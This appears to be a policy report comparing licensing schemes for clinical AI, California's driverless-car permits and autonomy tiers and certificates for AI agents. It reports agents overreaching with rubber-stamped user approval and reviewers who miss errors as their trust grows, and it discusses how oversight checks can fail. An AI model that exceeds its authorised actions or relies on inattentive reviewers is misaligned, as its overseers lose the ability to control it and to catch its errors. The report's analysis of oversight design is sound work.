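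Bergman described how this would work at a rural health centre that has lost most or all of its doctors. The system would first have to match or beat the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam, and on any relevant specialist exams. It would then treat a set number of patients at the centre while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well enough, it would get a licence for a defined set of tasks there, which could include taking patients' medical histories and suggesting what to do next. A clinician would still have to approve any prescription. The licence would last one or two years, with monitoring throughout.

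The exam would exclude few of today's leading models, so nearly all the useful evidence would have to come from the supervised period. But a centre without doctors has nobody to supervise the system. Doctors elsewhere could review the cases remotely, though they would see only what the system had recorded, as Utah's reviewers do. The system would also hand serious cases to a human, so the centre would need an arrangement with another that has doctors.

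Bergman and Bressman differ somewhat on what should be licensed. Under Bressman's plan, the developer gets a licence for a base model, and each hospital then decides how to use it. Bergman would license a system for a particular setting. He similarly criticised the White House's plan for reviewing powerful AI models before release, saying that the review would focus on the model although "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer". The Deep South crane accident lends some support to his approach, since the operator was certified for that type of crane but wasn't used to the one that collapsed. However, licensing every clinic's setup separately would cost far more, and small clinics would find the expense hardest to bear.

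### The Cicero Institute's bill

The most detailed proposal comes from the Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale. *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) is a model bill for state legislatures to adapt, and its current version dates from August. It would license the company that operates the AI service rather than the AI model.

Each licence has a letter and a number. The letter is not a rank. Class A covers services that rely on state law instead of FDA clearance, Class B covers those that the FDA has cleared, and Class C covers coaching, monitoring and therapy without diagnosis. The number, from L0 to L3, gives the degree of autonomy:

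| Level | What the system does | Does the company need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Gives information, or advice on conditions that are not urgent | No, but it may apply for one |
| L1 | Suggests diagnoses or treatment for critical or urgent conditions | Yes, if people rely on it in place of professional judgement |
| L2 | Carries out a diagnosis or treatment while a licensed human can intervene | Yes, apart from preventive services that order no drugs, tests or devices |
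| L3 | Diagnoses, treats or prescribes without a human in each case | Yes |

An L0 licence is really a certification, because the company could lawfully do the work without it. It mainly helps the company get paid or make agreements with clinics. L2 and L3 systems could both order prescription drugs other than controlled substances. Doctronic's system would count as L3 once doctors reviewed only a sample of its renewals.

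All new licences would be provisional for at least two years, though a company could apply for a full licence sooner by clearly showing that it met the benchmarks. During that time the state's licensing director could, but would not have to, limit where the AI practised, which conditions it treated or how many patients it saw, or require doctors to review a set number of cases. Some limits would also have large exceptions. A cap on patient numbers, for example, would not apply to consenting patients whom a doctor certified as having several chronic conditions or as unable to get a timely appointment with a human. A wrong prescription is most likely to be dangerous for patients with several chronic conditions.

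### The comparison with a prudent provider

To get a full licence, the company would have to show that its system performs at least as well as a "reasonably prudent human healthcare provider" in the same or a similar specialty. The director would have to publish benchmarks to test this. This improves on Utah's agreement, which had no thresholds.

The wording leaves open how good a prudent provider is. Suppose careful doctors catch 95 of every 100 renewals that ought to be stopped, and busy doctors working through a queue catch 70. A system that catches 80 is better than usual practice but well short of careful practice. "Prudent" suggests the careful doctor, but figures on usual practice will be much easier to collect, and a company would prefer them.

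A director who chose the stricter standard might not be able to impose it. Any benchmark that materially restricts what licensed systems may do, or creates a new barrier to entry, needs the votes of two-thirds of a nine-member advisory board, or six members. Four members must be licensed health professionals, though not necessarily doctors. One represents the public, and the other four come from fields such as health technology, ethics and patient safety. Those four could block a restriction that every clinician on the board supported. The director must also produce substantial evidence of a risk to patients and choose the least restrictive remedy. Cicero presents these requirements as protection against doctors who want to keep out competitors, which is a real danger in licensing. But a new kind of system has little record, so evidence of its risks may be hard to find until it has harmed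 someone.

### A licence on the company's word

The bill gives the director 30 days to check that an application is complete and then 90 days to decide on it, or 120 if it needs a full ethics review. If the director misses the second deadline, the company can obtain a provisional licence by submitting a statement in which a company official swears, under penalty of perjury, that the company has met all the minimum requirements for "insurance, bonding, safety, reporting, and compliance". The licence takes effect immediately and lasts 90 days or until the director makes a final decision, whichever comes first.

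So a company that applied on 1 January and heard nothing could be treating patients by early May, and its licence would lapse around the end of July. The clause is not limited to supervised systems, so an L3 system, which the bill's notice to patients describes as having no "routine human clinical oversight", could also start this way.

The state would have issued the licence without any of its officials judging the system's skill. The bill's application requirements include malpractice insurance, criminal background checks, a medical director and a bond of at least $50,000, but none of these shows whether the system can renew a prescription safely. The director is also supposed to set performance benchmarks for getting a licence. If the director had already published them, the company's official would be swearing that the system met them, and nobody outside the company would have checked.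 If the director had not, the official would have no benchmarks to swear to, and the licence would be like a union card issued without a test.

The threat of perjury would deter lies about insurance. It would do little to prevent overoptimistic claims about performance, because an official who honestly believes the company's own flattering test results commits no crime by swearing to them. A carpenter who ticks "Doors & Hardware" on the union's skills form may also be overconfident, but a foreman will see the first door. With an L3 system, the first person to see a mistake would probably be the patient. At 200 patients a day, the system could treat 18,000 people in 90 days, and a 1% rate of serious errors would harm 180 of them.

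The damage has some limits. The director can end the licence at any time by deciding the application, and a well-staffed office would never miss the deadline. The bill also makes a director-approved plan for winding down the business a condition of every licence. A company whose plan the director had not yet read could hardly swear that it had met every requirement, so a court might read the clause more narrowly than its drafters intended.

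Cicero supports the clause because officials can block an application by never answering it, and because patients without a doctor suffer from the delay. Both points are fair. But a missed deadline shows only that an office was slow, and offices with too few people who understand the applications are the most likely to be slow. A legislature could discourage stalling with less risk by limiting the default licence to L2 work, with a doctor approving each decision.

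A default licence might also lead to recognition in a second state. The bill lets a company in good standing under another state's comparable scheme apply for recognition, and it doesn't exclude companies first licensed because of a missed deadline. The second state could still examine the application, but it might reasonably assume that the first state had already done so.

The bill's treatment of liability is the opposite of Bressman's. It would cap damages for pain and suffering when a company with a provisional licence had substantially complied with the law, except in cases such as gross negligence. Patients could still recover their financial losses in full. But the cap would apply at the stage when the least is known about the company's system, and for an L3 company it would apply while no clinician shared the responsibility.

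### Earlier and parallel versions

The January version, Cicero Institute's *The AI Medical Services Act*, already included the sworn statement. It gave an 11-member board the power to grant and revoke licences, with seats reserved for a doctor, a nurse, a pharmacist and a psychologist. In the August version, the board only advised, and one official made the decisions. The provisional period also changed from at most two years to at least two, which makes the August version stricter on that point.

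The August text also loosened the rules on records. Both texts require a company to keep a copy of each version of its system for two years so that investigators can replay a decision, but the August text excuses components the company can't access and gives general-purpose language models as an example. If such a model made a mistake, investigators might be able to recover the instructions it received but not the model itself.

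The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) brings state legislators and businesses together to write model laws. Its *Clinical AI Services Act* has the same licence classes, autonomy levels and sworn-statement clause as Cicero's August text. ALEC labels the act a draft submitted by a member. Such drafts become official ALEC policy only after a task force debates them and the legislators on ALEC's board approve them.

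### The American Medical Association's objection

The American Medical Association, the country's largest doctors' organisation, opposes licensing AI as a physician. An article on its latest policy has the headline "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI", and the AMA presents the policy as a limit on a technology that can still help doctors. The policy followed a resolution submitted in March. AMA's *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026) asked for model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers", and included a reference to Doctronic.

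In June the American Medical Association's delegates voted to seek laws under which AI tools would work in a doctor-led team and "at the direction of the treating physician". According to *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026), the tools would also need auditable data showing that they were safe and effective. Pierce adds in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* that the delegates opposed letting autonomous systems replace doctors in insurers' coverage decisions.

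Part of this disagreement is about titles. Bressman's plan compares AI to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant rather than a physician. A system with a restricted licence and a supervising doctor could fit the association's June policy quite well. Bergman's autonomous systems could not fit it because no treating physician directs each case, and Utah's third phase probably would not fit it for the same reason.

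Doctors would lose work to licensed AI systems, so their association has a stake in whether the systems are licensed, as professions usually do in licensing debates. Its demand for evidence is still a good one. Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, reports that the framework for AI agents it published in October requires AI to earn clinical authority through evidence. If AI can earn that authority, some evidence would presumably be enough, and a flat rule against autonomous decisions would leave developers with no reason to collect it.

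Some doctors doubt that supervision will always improve the result. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion piece in *JAMA*, disputes the view that AI should only assist. It disagrees especially with Wachter, who expects the best care to come from doctors using AI and calls care from AI alone medicine's "economy class". Khosla Ventures, a firm that invests in technology companies, features the piece on its website. Wachter's view fits his support for licensing, since care from AI alone may still be a great improvement for a patient who would otherwise wait weeks. His view also implies that a licence should not lead patients to think the two kinds of care are equal.

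### Who is responsible, and who would know enough to judge

Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) discuss Bressman's plan in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial published alongside it in the same journal. They call the plan a "clever thought experiment" and like its flexibility. They agree that generative models make errors rather like human ones, such as lapses of judgement. But they think a central regulator will still have to assess each model's particular dangers before anyone uses it. They call responsibility for the system's decisions and liability for its errors "a thorny question", and are unsure whether anyone could build an AI licensing body with expertise comparable to that of medical boards.

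Bressman and his co-authors partly anticipate the doubt about expertise by suggesting how existing bodies could divide the work, though ideally they would create a federal digital licensing board. The FDA could assess models before release, which would spare developers 50 separate state applications. Hospitals with AI expertise could run the residencies, and state medical boards could handle discipline, with a federal body to keep their standards consistent. Medical boards would then mostly judge harm to patients, which they understand, but they would need outside help to determine whether a model was faulty or a clinic had set it up badly.

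Bergman would have Congress create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the federal health department, funded by fees from developers. Specialist boards and the bodies that accredit hospitals and residencies would help set the benchmarks, and the office's certification would bind the states. He would discourage states from judging clinical competence themselves and leave them to handle scope of practice, supervision and enforcement. Cicero's approach is nearly the opposite, with each state judging competence and treating the AI service as medical practice to keep it separate from federally regulated devices.

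A federal office could afford specialists whom a small state could not, but one mistaken approval would affect the whole country. Bergman would guard against this by requiring hospitals to test each system on their own patients. He cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a program for detecting a dangerous reaction to infection, to show that a vendor's good results may not carry over to another hospital. His rural health centre would be among the least able to run such a test.

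The sliding scale of liability addresses the editorial's point about responsibility when an AI is fully supervised or clearly autonomous, but it leaves cases in between, such as the dizzy patient's, to the courts. Bressman told Penn LDI that if states experiment with licences while Congress has not acted, they should set clear standards "rather than letting model developers set the terms". A licence based on a company's own sworn statement would be hard to reconcile with that advice.

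## California's staged permits for driverless cars

Licences for clinical AI are still proposals, but California already permits AI systems to drive on public roads, in stages. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which also licenses human drivers, lets a company run its cars first with a safety driver, then with nobody at the wheel, and finally as a service for the public. Cruise, owned by General Motors, reached the last stage but lost its permission in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian along the street. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, also reached the last stage and reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

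### The three permits

The California DMV adopted its current rules in April 2026. Its *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to test its cars first in controlled conditions that imitate the roads they will use. The company can then apply to test on public roads with a safety driver ready to take over. It needs $5 million of cover for injuries and damage. Each safety driver must have held a licence for three years, have a nearly clean driving record and complete the company's training.

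Before removing the safety driver, the company must drive 50,000 miles in autonomous mode with one on board. It must report crashes, hard braking and every system failure that made the safety driver take over. It must also certify that remote staff will answer emergency crews within 30 seconds. For the third permit, which covers deployment, the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires another 50,000 miles with nobody in the driver's seat. Heavy trucks need ten times as many miles at each stage.

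| Permit | Public-road miles needed first | Passengers | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | None | Free rides only | After two years, unless renewed |
| Testing without a driver | 50,000 with a safety driver | Free rides only | After two years, unless renewed |
| Deployment | Another 50,000 without a driver | The public, though fares need a second agency's approval | Only if the DMV withdraws it or the company gives it up |

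At every stage the company also submits a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that its system is safe enough. The DMV may consult outside experts about it, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). But the company does the driving and writes the argument, so the DMV depends heavily on what the company tells it.

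The DMV has to be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", but Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the rules don't define the term. The rules also set no maximum number of crashes or failures. The mileage is a time-served requirement, like the patient counts in Utah's phases, although the DMV can also use the reports to judge the system.

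A deployment permit is about as specific as a welder's qualification. The company declares the areas, types of road, weather and hours in which its cars can drive themselves, and certifies that they cannot do so outside those conditions. It needs new approval, and normally another 25,000 test miles, to add an area, a type of road or a new model of car, or to raise the top speed by more than 15 mph.

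That list does not include new driving software. A company has to tell the DMV which software version each test car runs, but once it has a deployment permit, it can replace the software without a new application as long as the declared limits stay the same. The rules also require companies to make updates that improve safety. Allowing updates without a new application is reasonable, since slow approval could leave a known fault on the road for months, but an update can also introduce a fault that the 100,000 test miles could not have revealed.

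### Permission to carry paying passengers

A company that wants to charge for rides also needs approval from the state's utilities commission (CPUC), which also regulates hired cars with drivers. The commission reviews a passenger safety plan and leaves road safety to the DMV, according to CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). The plan covers, for example, how a blind passenger finds the right car and what happens if somebody threatens the people inside.

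The commission has its own stages, and a company can be further along with one agency than with the other. In 2026 Nuro said it was one of five companies with a DMV permit to test without a driver, but its commission permit was for a pilot with a driver, according to Future Transport-News' *Nuro receives California permit to test robotaxi passenger service*.

California has expanded Waymo's permission area by area. In August 2023 the commission let it charge for driverless rides in San Francisco and part of neighbouring San Mateo County. Parts of Los Angeles followed in March 2024 and San José in May 2025. In November 2025 the DMV approved further parts of northern and southern California and a new vehicle, the Ojai. The commission approved the matching safety plan nine months later.

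San Diego's transit agency objected to the last expansion. It worried that stopped cars would block its trolley tracks, citing a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, and it wanted local governments to have a say. Commission staff asked Waymo how it would protect passengers and the public during a major disruption, but replied to the agency that road safety was the DMV's job and that local control was a policy question for another proceeding. The DMV had already approved the area more than two months before the agency could protest to the commission.

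### The Cruise collision

The commission approved Cruise's and Waymo's paid driverless services on 10 August 2023, according to CPUC's proposed *Track 1A Decision* (2026). Cruise also held DMV permits for deployment and for testing without a driver. On the evening of 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian on a crossing in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car.

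According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the Cruise car then braked hard but ran over the woman before it stopped. With her still underneath, it started to pull over and travelled about 20 feet, reaching 7 mph, before stopping again on top of her.

Cruise met DMV and highway patrol officials the next day and showed them video from the car's cameras. The video ended when the car first stopped, and according to the DMV, Cruise did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV found out about the second movement from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October.

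On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment permit. It concluded that the cars were unsafe for public use, because they might not respond properly when a pedestrian was involved, and found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. A parallel order, California DMV's *Order of Suspension*, stopped driverless testing. Neither order covered testing with a safety driver. Both suspensions took effect immediately, and California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave no end date. Cruise could ask for a hearing within five days, but its driverless cars had to stay off the road in the meantime.

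### Suspending every copy at once

If a human driver had done the same thing, the state might have taken away that person's licence but not anyone else's, because one person's bad decision is weak evidence about other drivers. The Cruise cars shared their software, so any of them would probably have pulled over in the same circumstances. The DMV therefore had good reason to treat one car's mistake as a fault in the whole fleet.

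The 22 days between the collision and the suspension are harder to defend. The rest of the fleet could keep driving meanwhile, presumably with the same fault. The DMV lacked the full video for the first 11 days, and the suspension came 11 days after it got the video. A faster suspension would have required either an honest account from Cruise on 3 October or a way for the DMV to get the recordings without relying on the company. The current rules require a separate recorder that saves at least the 30 seconds before a collision. That would help explain a crash, but it might miss what the car does afterwards, which was what mattered here.

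The DMV's two reasons for the suspension also call for different remedies. Cruise could fix the pullover fault with one software update to every car, which is far easier than retraining thousands of drivers. But an update would not make the company's reports more trustworthy, and most of the permit process relies on them. A regulator might therefore have to keep a repaired system off the road until it could trust the company again.

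Suspending a whole fleet also removes a service that may be safer, on average, than what replaces it. San Francisco still had taxis and buses when Cruise stopped, but a town whose clinics relied on one AI system for prescription renewals might have too few pharmacists to take over the next morning. The state would then be reluctant to suspend even a system it thought was dangerous. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring clinics to keep a plan for working without the system, and perhaps by limiting how many clinics could depend on the same one.

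The 2026 rules give the DMV milder options, such as cutting the number of cars, the area or the hours, or putting a safety driver back in the car. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also lists limits on speed and weather. If the DMV suspends a permit because of a federal safety recall, the suspension covers only the recalled vehicles. Other cars can therefore keep running when one model has a faulty sensor, but a fault in shared software could still lead to a suspension that covers the whole fleet. Since July 2026, police have been able to send a company a formal notice when its car breaks a traffic law, so the DMV may hear about a problem before anyone is hurt.

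### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes a regularly updated comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers. It takes its own crashes from the reports that federal rules require. The human figures come from police records in the same cities, adjusted towards the streets where Waymo drives most. The latest update covers the 271.3 million driverless miles, in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta:

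| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. Waymo was involved in about 183 crashes that injured somebody. Average human drivers would have had about 1,024 over the same distance. For crashes that caused serious injury or death, the figures are about 3 and 58. The improvement is greatest at junctions, with 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. It is smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169, perhaps because another driver can still hit a carefully driven car from behind.

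Waymo evaluates its own safety, which invites criticism, but it publishes the underlying data. Its method comes from peer-reviewed research by its own staff, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles. An independent study supports the main result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

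The institute's results varied more by city. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco, but its figure is for injury crashes, covers a longer period and uses a benchmark weighted towards the streets where its cars drive most.

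The human benchmark has weaknesses too. About a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for them, using a national estimate that may not fit each city. The benchmark also leaves out freeways and doesn't adjust for the time of day. It includes drunk and exhausted drivers, which makes sense for judging whether the cars make a city safer, but it doesn't show whether a Waymo is safer than a sober taxi driver. Waymo says no suitable public data exists to test that.

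The count of serious crashes is also slightly uncertain, because Waymo classes a case as unknown until it obtains the police report. Only about three have been counted, so three more would double the rate, though it would still be far below the human rate.

The institute could not do the same calculation for Cruise, because federal rules do not require companies to report mileage and only Waymo volunteered its driverless miles. The institute found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise cars, including those with a safety driver, but could not tell whether that was a lot for the distance driven. It concluded that the federal system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. California's new rules do require companies to report mileage.

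### Why a short road test is enough for people

A person gets a driving licence after a knowledge test and a few miles on the road with an examiner. As with medical exams, this works because the examiner can assume a lot about a person. Even someone who has never driven knows what a pedestrian is and that you must not drive off with a person under the car. The Cruise car could drive around San Francisco at night, but it drove off with a person under it.

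A rare fault also matters more in a fleet. Suppose a driver makes a dangerous mistake once in every million miles. A person who drives 10,000 miles a year would make it about once a century, while a fleet that drives 10 million miles a month would make it ten times a month.

Yet even 100,000 test miles reveal little about injuries. Waymo's human benchmark shows how many crashes average drivers would have over various distances:

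| Miles driven | Expected injury crashes | Expected crashes with serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (California's minimum before deployment) | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| 1 million | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| 14.3 million | 54 | 3 |

A system twice as dangerous as the average driver would have a 47% chance of completing the 100,000 miles without injuring anyone. By the rule of dividing three by the number of cases, a company would need about 14.3 million miles without a serious crash, or 143 times California's minimum, to show that its serious crash rate was below that of human drivers.

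The minimum is therefore useful mainly for finding common faults. Hard braking and takeovers by the safety driver happen often enough to count, and simulations and test tracks can cover rare events that someone has anticipated. But the DMV has to decide on deployment before anyone can measure the rate of serious injuries, because only a large fleet on ordinary roads can drive far enough to measure it. This is a strong argument for widening permission gradually. If Waymo's crash rate had been high in San Francisco, the state could have found out before the cars reached San Diego.

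### Scoring a driver

Driving safety is unusually easy to measure. A crash happens at a particular time and place, and the car's sensors record it. The other driver, the police or an insurer may also report it, so a company would struggle to hide many serious crashes. Everyone can measure crashes per mile, and states have counted human drivers' crashes and miles for years, so there was already a benchmark when driverless cars arrived.

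Most licensed work has no ready record of errors, or of how often people make them. A regulator can count the prescriptions an AI system renews as easily as the miles a driverless car travels. But it would have to pay doctors to find the errors in those renewals, and pay them again to find out how often human prescribers make the same ones.

Even with cars, the scoring took a lot of work. The IIHS researchers first had to remove duplicate reports and incidents that weren't real crashes. They then went through the remaining 736 crashes and judged that a person would have reported 22% of them to the police.

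Crash rates also leave out some of the harm, such as when a car blocks a trolley line or a fire engine without hitting anyone. California now requires companies to report cars that get stuck in traffic lanes, and to direct their fleets away from an emergency within two minutes of an official's message. A human benchmark for these problems would be much harder to find, because drivers seldom file a report when they block a street.

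## Apprentice-style tiers and autonomy certificates for AI agents

When an AI agent writes a bad letter, there is no crash report, and the nearest equivalent is a correction by the person who checks its work. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes promoting an agent when its supervisor needs to correct it less often. An earlier paper, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), proposes that an outside body certify how independently an agent behaves.

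### Four states for each skill

A digital apprentice has a separate rank for each skill, so an agent that books appointments alone may still need approval for every prescription renewal. Each skill starts in an observe-only state, in which the agent studies how a professional works and produces nothing. In the sandbox state, it writes drafts and a supervisor reviews all of them. In the draft state, it produces work intended for real use, but a human approves each item before it has any outside effect. In the autonomous state, the agent works alone under monitoring, and a human steps in only for exceptions. The eight pay periods of a carpentry apprenticeship, by contrast, do not change what the apprentice may do.

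The agent needs only a set number of sessions and a human's authorisation to move from observing to the sandbox. Every later promotion requires evidence of skill as well as a recorded human decision. The system automatically moves a skill down a state when corrections rise above a second limit or when the agent's cases differ too much from familiar ones. The agent then has to earn the promotion again. This asymmetry makes sense because delaying a demotion could harm a patient, which is worse than wasting some of the supervisor's time by delaying a promotion.

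### The promotion rule

The system divides the agent's work on one skill into consecutive windows of equal size and calculates the correction rate, *ρ*, for each. An agent can move up after window *t* if it meets these conditions:

- Its correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier: *ρ*(*W*ₜ) < *ρ*(*W*ₜ₋₃).
- The rate is no higher than a fixed limit: *ρ*(*W*ₜ) ≤ *τ*.
- If the organisation has a validated program for scoring quality, enough of the outputs reach an acceptable score.
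- A human authorises the promotion.

Weber and Taneja give no value for the limit. Suppose a clinic sets it at 5%, uses windows of 50 outputs and has no scoring program. Its pharmacist makes 8, 5, 4 and 2 corrections in the first four windows:

| Window | Corrections | Correction rate | Share of errors caught if the agent always makes eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 16% | 100% |
| 2 | 5 | 10% | 63% |
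| 3 | 4 | 8% | 50% |
| 4 | 2 | 4% | 25% |

The fourth window's 4% is below both the first window's 16% and the 5% limit, so a human may promote the agent.

Good agents can fail the requirement to improve. An agent that needed one correction in the first window and one in the fourth would fail because its 2% rate had not fallen, and an agent with a perfect first window could not improve. A clinic could avoid this by waiving the requirement for any agent that had stayed under the limit throughout.

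Fifty outputs is also a small sample. An agent that gets 8% of its work wrong has about a 23% chance of making at most two errors in a window, so it could meet the limit by luck even if the reviewer makes no mistakes. It gets another chance in each new window.

### When the reviewer misses errors

Suppose the pharmacist caught only half the errors in the fourth window. The agent then made four errors instead of two, so its true error rate was 8% and the promotion was a false pass. An agent that is wrong 8% of the time would meet the limit in about 68% of windows if the reviewer caught half its errors, compared with 23% if the reviewer caught them all.

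The agent may not even have improved. The last column of the table shows a hypothetical case where the agent makes eight errors in every window while the pharmacist checks its work less and less carefully. The correction counts are the same in both cases, so they can't show whether the agent improved or the pharmacist became less careful.

The pharmacist may catch fewer than half the errors. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) describes a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained errors, and 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal with them adequately. If the pharmacist also caught only a quarter of the errors, two corrections would imply eight errors, the same 16% rate as in the first window.

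Reviewers also seem to get worse as a session goes on. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a study Anthropic ran with Claude Code, its coding agent, which can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. A fall of that size would cut corrections by roughly 70% even if the agent had not improved, almost as much as the drop from eight to two in the example.

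Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most of the requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user. Still, real users approve 97% of such requests. Most of the commands are presumably safe, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that developers under pressure to deliver may also approve out of habit or tiredness.

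An AI system's good record can make its reviewers less careful. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they thought came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. An AI agent in an apprentice tier also comes up for promotion after a run of good work, when its supervisor has most reason to trust it.

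Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of requests to run a single command. Experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). A clinic's pharmacist might therefore review an agent's work better if asked about fewer, larger decisions.

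### Measuring the reviewer

Weber and Taneja recognise the problem and recommend "periodic seeded checks", in which the organisation plants known errors among the agent's outputs. It can then use the share of planted errors that the reviewer catches to correct the agent's score. If the pharmacist corrects 4% of the real outputs and catches half of the planted errors, the agent's true error rate is about 4% ÷ 0.5, or 8%.

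The clinic would need many planted errors. If the pharmacist caught five out of ten, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 19% to 81%, which would put the agent's error rate between about 5% and 21%. With 50 caught out of 100, the range for the agent's error rate narrows to between about 7% and 10%. The planted errors also have to be as hard to spot as the real ones, or the clinic will overestimate the pharmacist's catch rate.

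*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists other measures, such as watching how acceptance rates shift as reviewers tire, rotating reviewers between tasks, and having them regularly do the work without AI. These measures take staff time, which the clinic hoped to save by using an agent. But many organisations have little besides human review to rely on. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of 86 deployed systems found that 74% depended primarily on human evaluation.

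A scoring program could provide a second check, but many such programs are language models, which have trouble detecting omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested whether models could detect that an AI-written clinical note had left out a fact from the consultation. None of eight ordinary designs was usable for judging an individual note. The best redesigned method caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. An agent that fails to ask about dizziness will pass both checks if a tired pharmacist and a scoring model both miss the omission.

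The demotion rule has a related weakness. Once the agent works alone, the human looks only at exceptions, so there may be few corrections to count. The clinic would have to keep reviewing a random sample of autonomous work for the correction rate to be reliable.

### What the pilot tested

Weber and Taneja tested part of their system on 40 to 60 prompts per comparison. One language model wrote answers in the style of a particular professional, and another scored them from 0 to 1 on six qualities, such as whether they gave a clear next step. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system turned the professional's material into explicit guidance on method and style. The average fell to 0.930 when the requests moved to a new topic, then returned to 0.957 after the system changed how it produced answers.

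This suggests that software can detect a drop in a score and respond to it. It isn't evidence for the promotion rule, because the pilot never promoted or demoted an agent. The scores also predate any human check of the answers. The same model scored and ranked the candidate answers, so choosing the answer it ranked highest could raise the average even if a professional would have seen no difference. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that they report no confidence intervals or significance tests. Both work for Pheo Inc, a company that would presumably benefit if organisations adopted their approach.

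### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy by what is left for its user to do. The user can be a person or another AI agent. Their five levels might look like this for an agent that helps a pharmacist with renewals:

| Level | User's role | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Looks up a drug interaction when the pharmacist asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | Prepares some renewals while the pharmacist does others, and the pharmacist can take over at any point |
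| 3 | Consultant | Plans and prepares the renewals, and asks the pharmacist for advice along the way |
| 4 | Approver | Works through the queue and asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential |
| 5 | Observer | Works through the queue alone, while the pharmacist can only watch or switch it off |

A developer chooses an agent's level of autonomy when designing it. A very capable agent can still consult its user before every step, and a simple one can run alone on a narrow task.

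To get a certificate, the developer gives an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The autonomy case resembles the safety case that California requires for driverless cars. The outside body, which could be a government agency, a non-profit or a company, runs its own private tests. If the agent passes, the body issues a certificate giving the highest level at which the agent may operate with a particular model, instructions and tools in a particular environment.

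The certificate lapses when any of these change, rather than through disuse as a welder's qualification does, and the developer then has to renew it. Giving the agent a tool that can edit a database would require renewal, and so would moving it from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. The body could review minor changes faster.

However, the certificate doesn't measure whether the agent is good at its job. A Level 3 agent could faithfully consult the pharmacist and still prepare bad renewals. Feng and colleagues propose a separate test that comes closer to measuring skill. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it misses the pass mark, it tries again with a helper who only approves or rejects its actions, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until it passes. A clinic could use the least help the agent needs to pass to estimate how much of a pharmacist's time to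 set aside. But a pharmacist with a long queue may pay less attention than the helper did in the test.

The difference between levels can also disappear when users approve requests without paying attention. Feng and colleagues note that if a Level 4 agent needs only a simple approval to do what a Level 5 agent does alone, the two carry similar risks. They list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the problems developers still have to solve. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which users in one condition wrote their own rules for when an agent had to ask them. Agents in that condition carried out 148 actions that went too far, and users had personally approved 133 of them.

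### Staying within authorised limits

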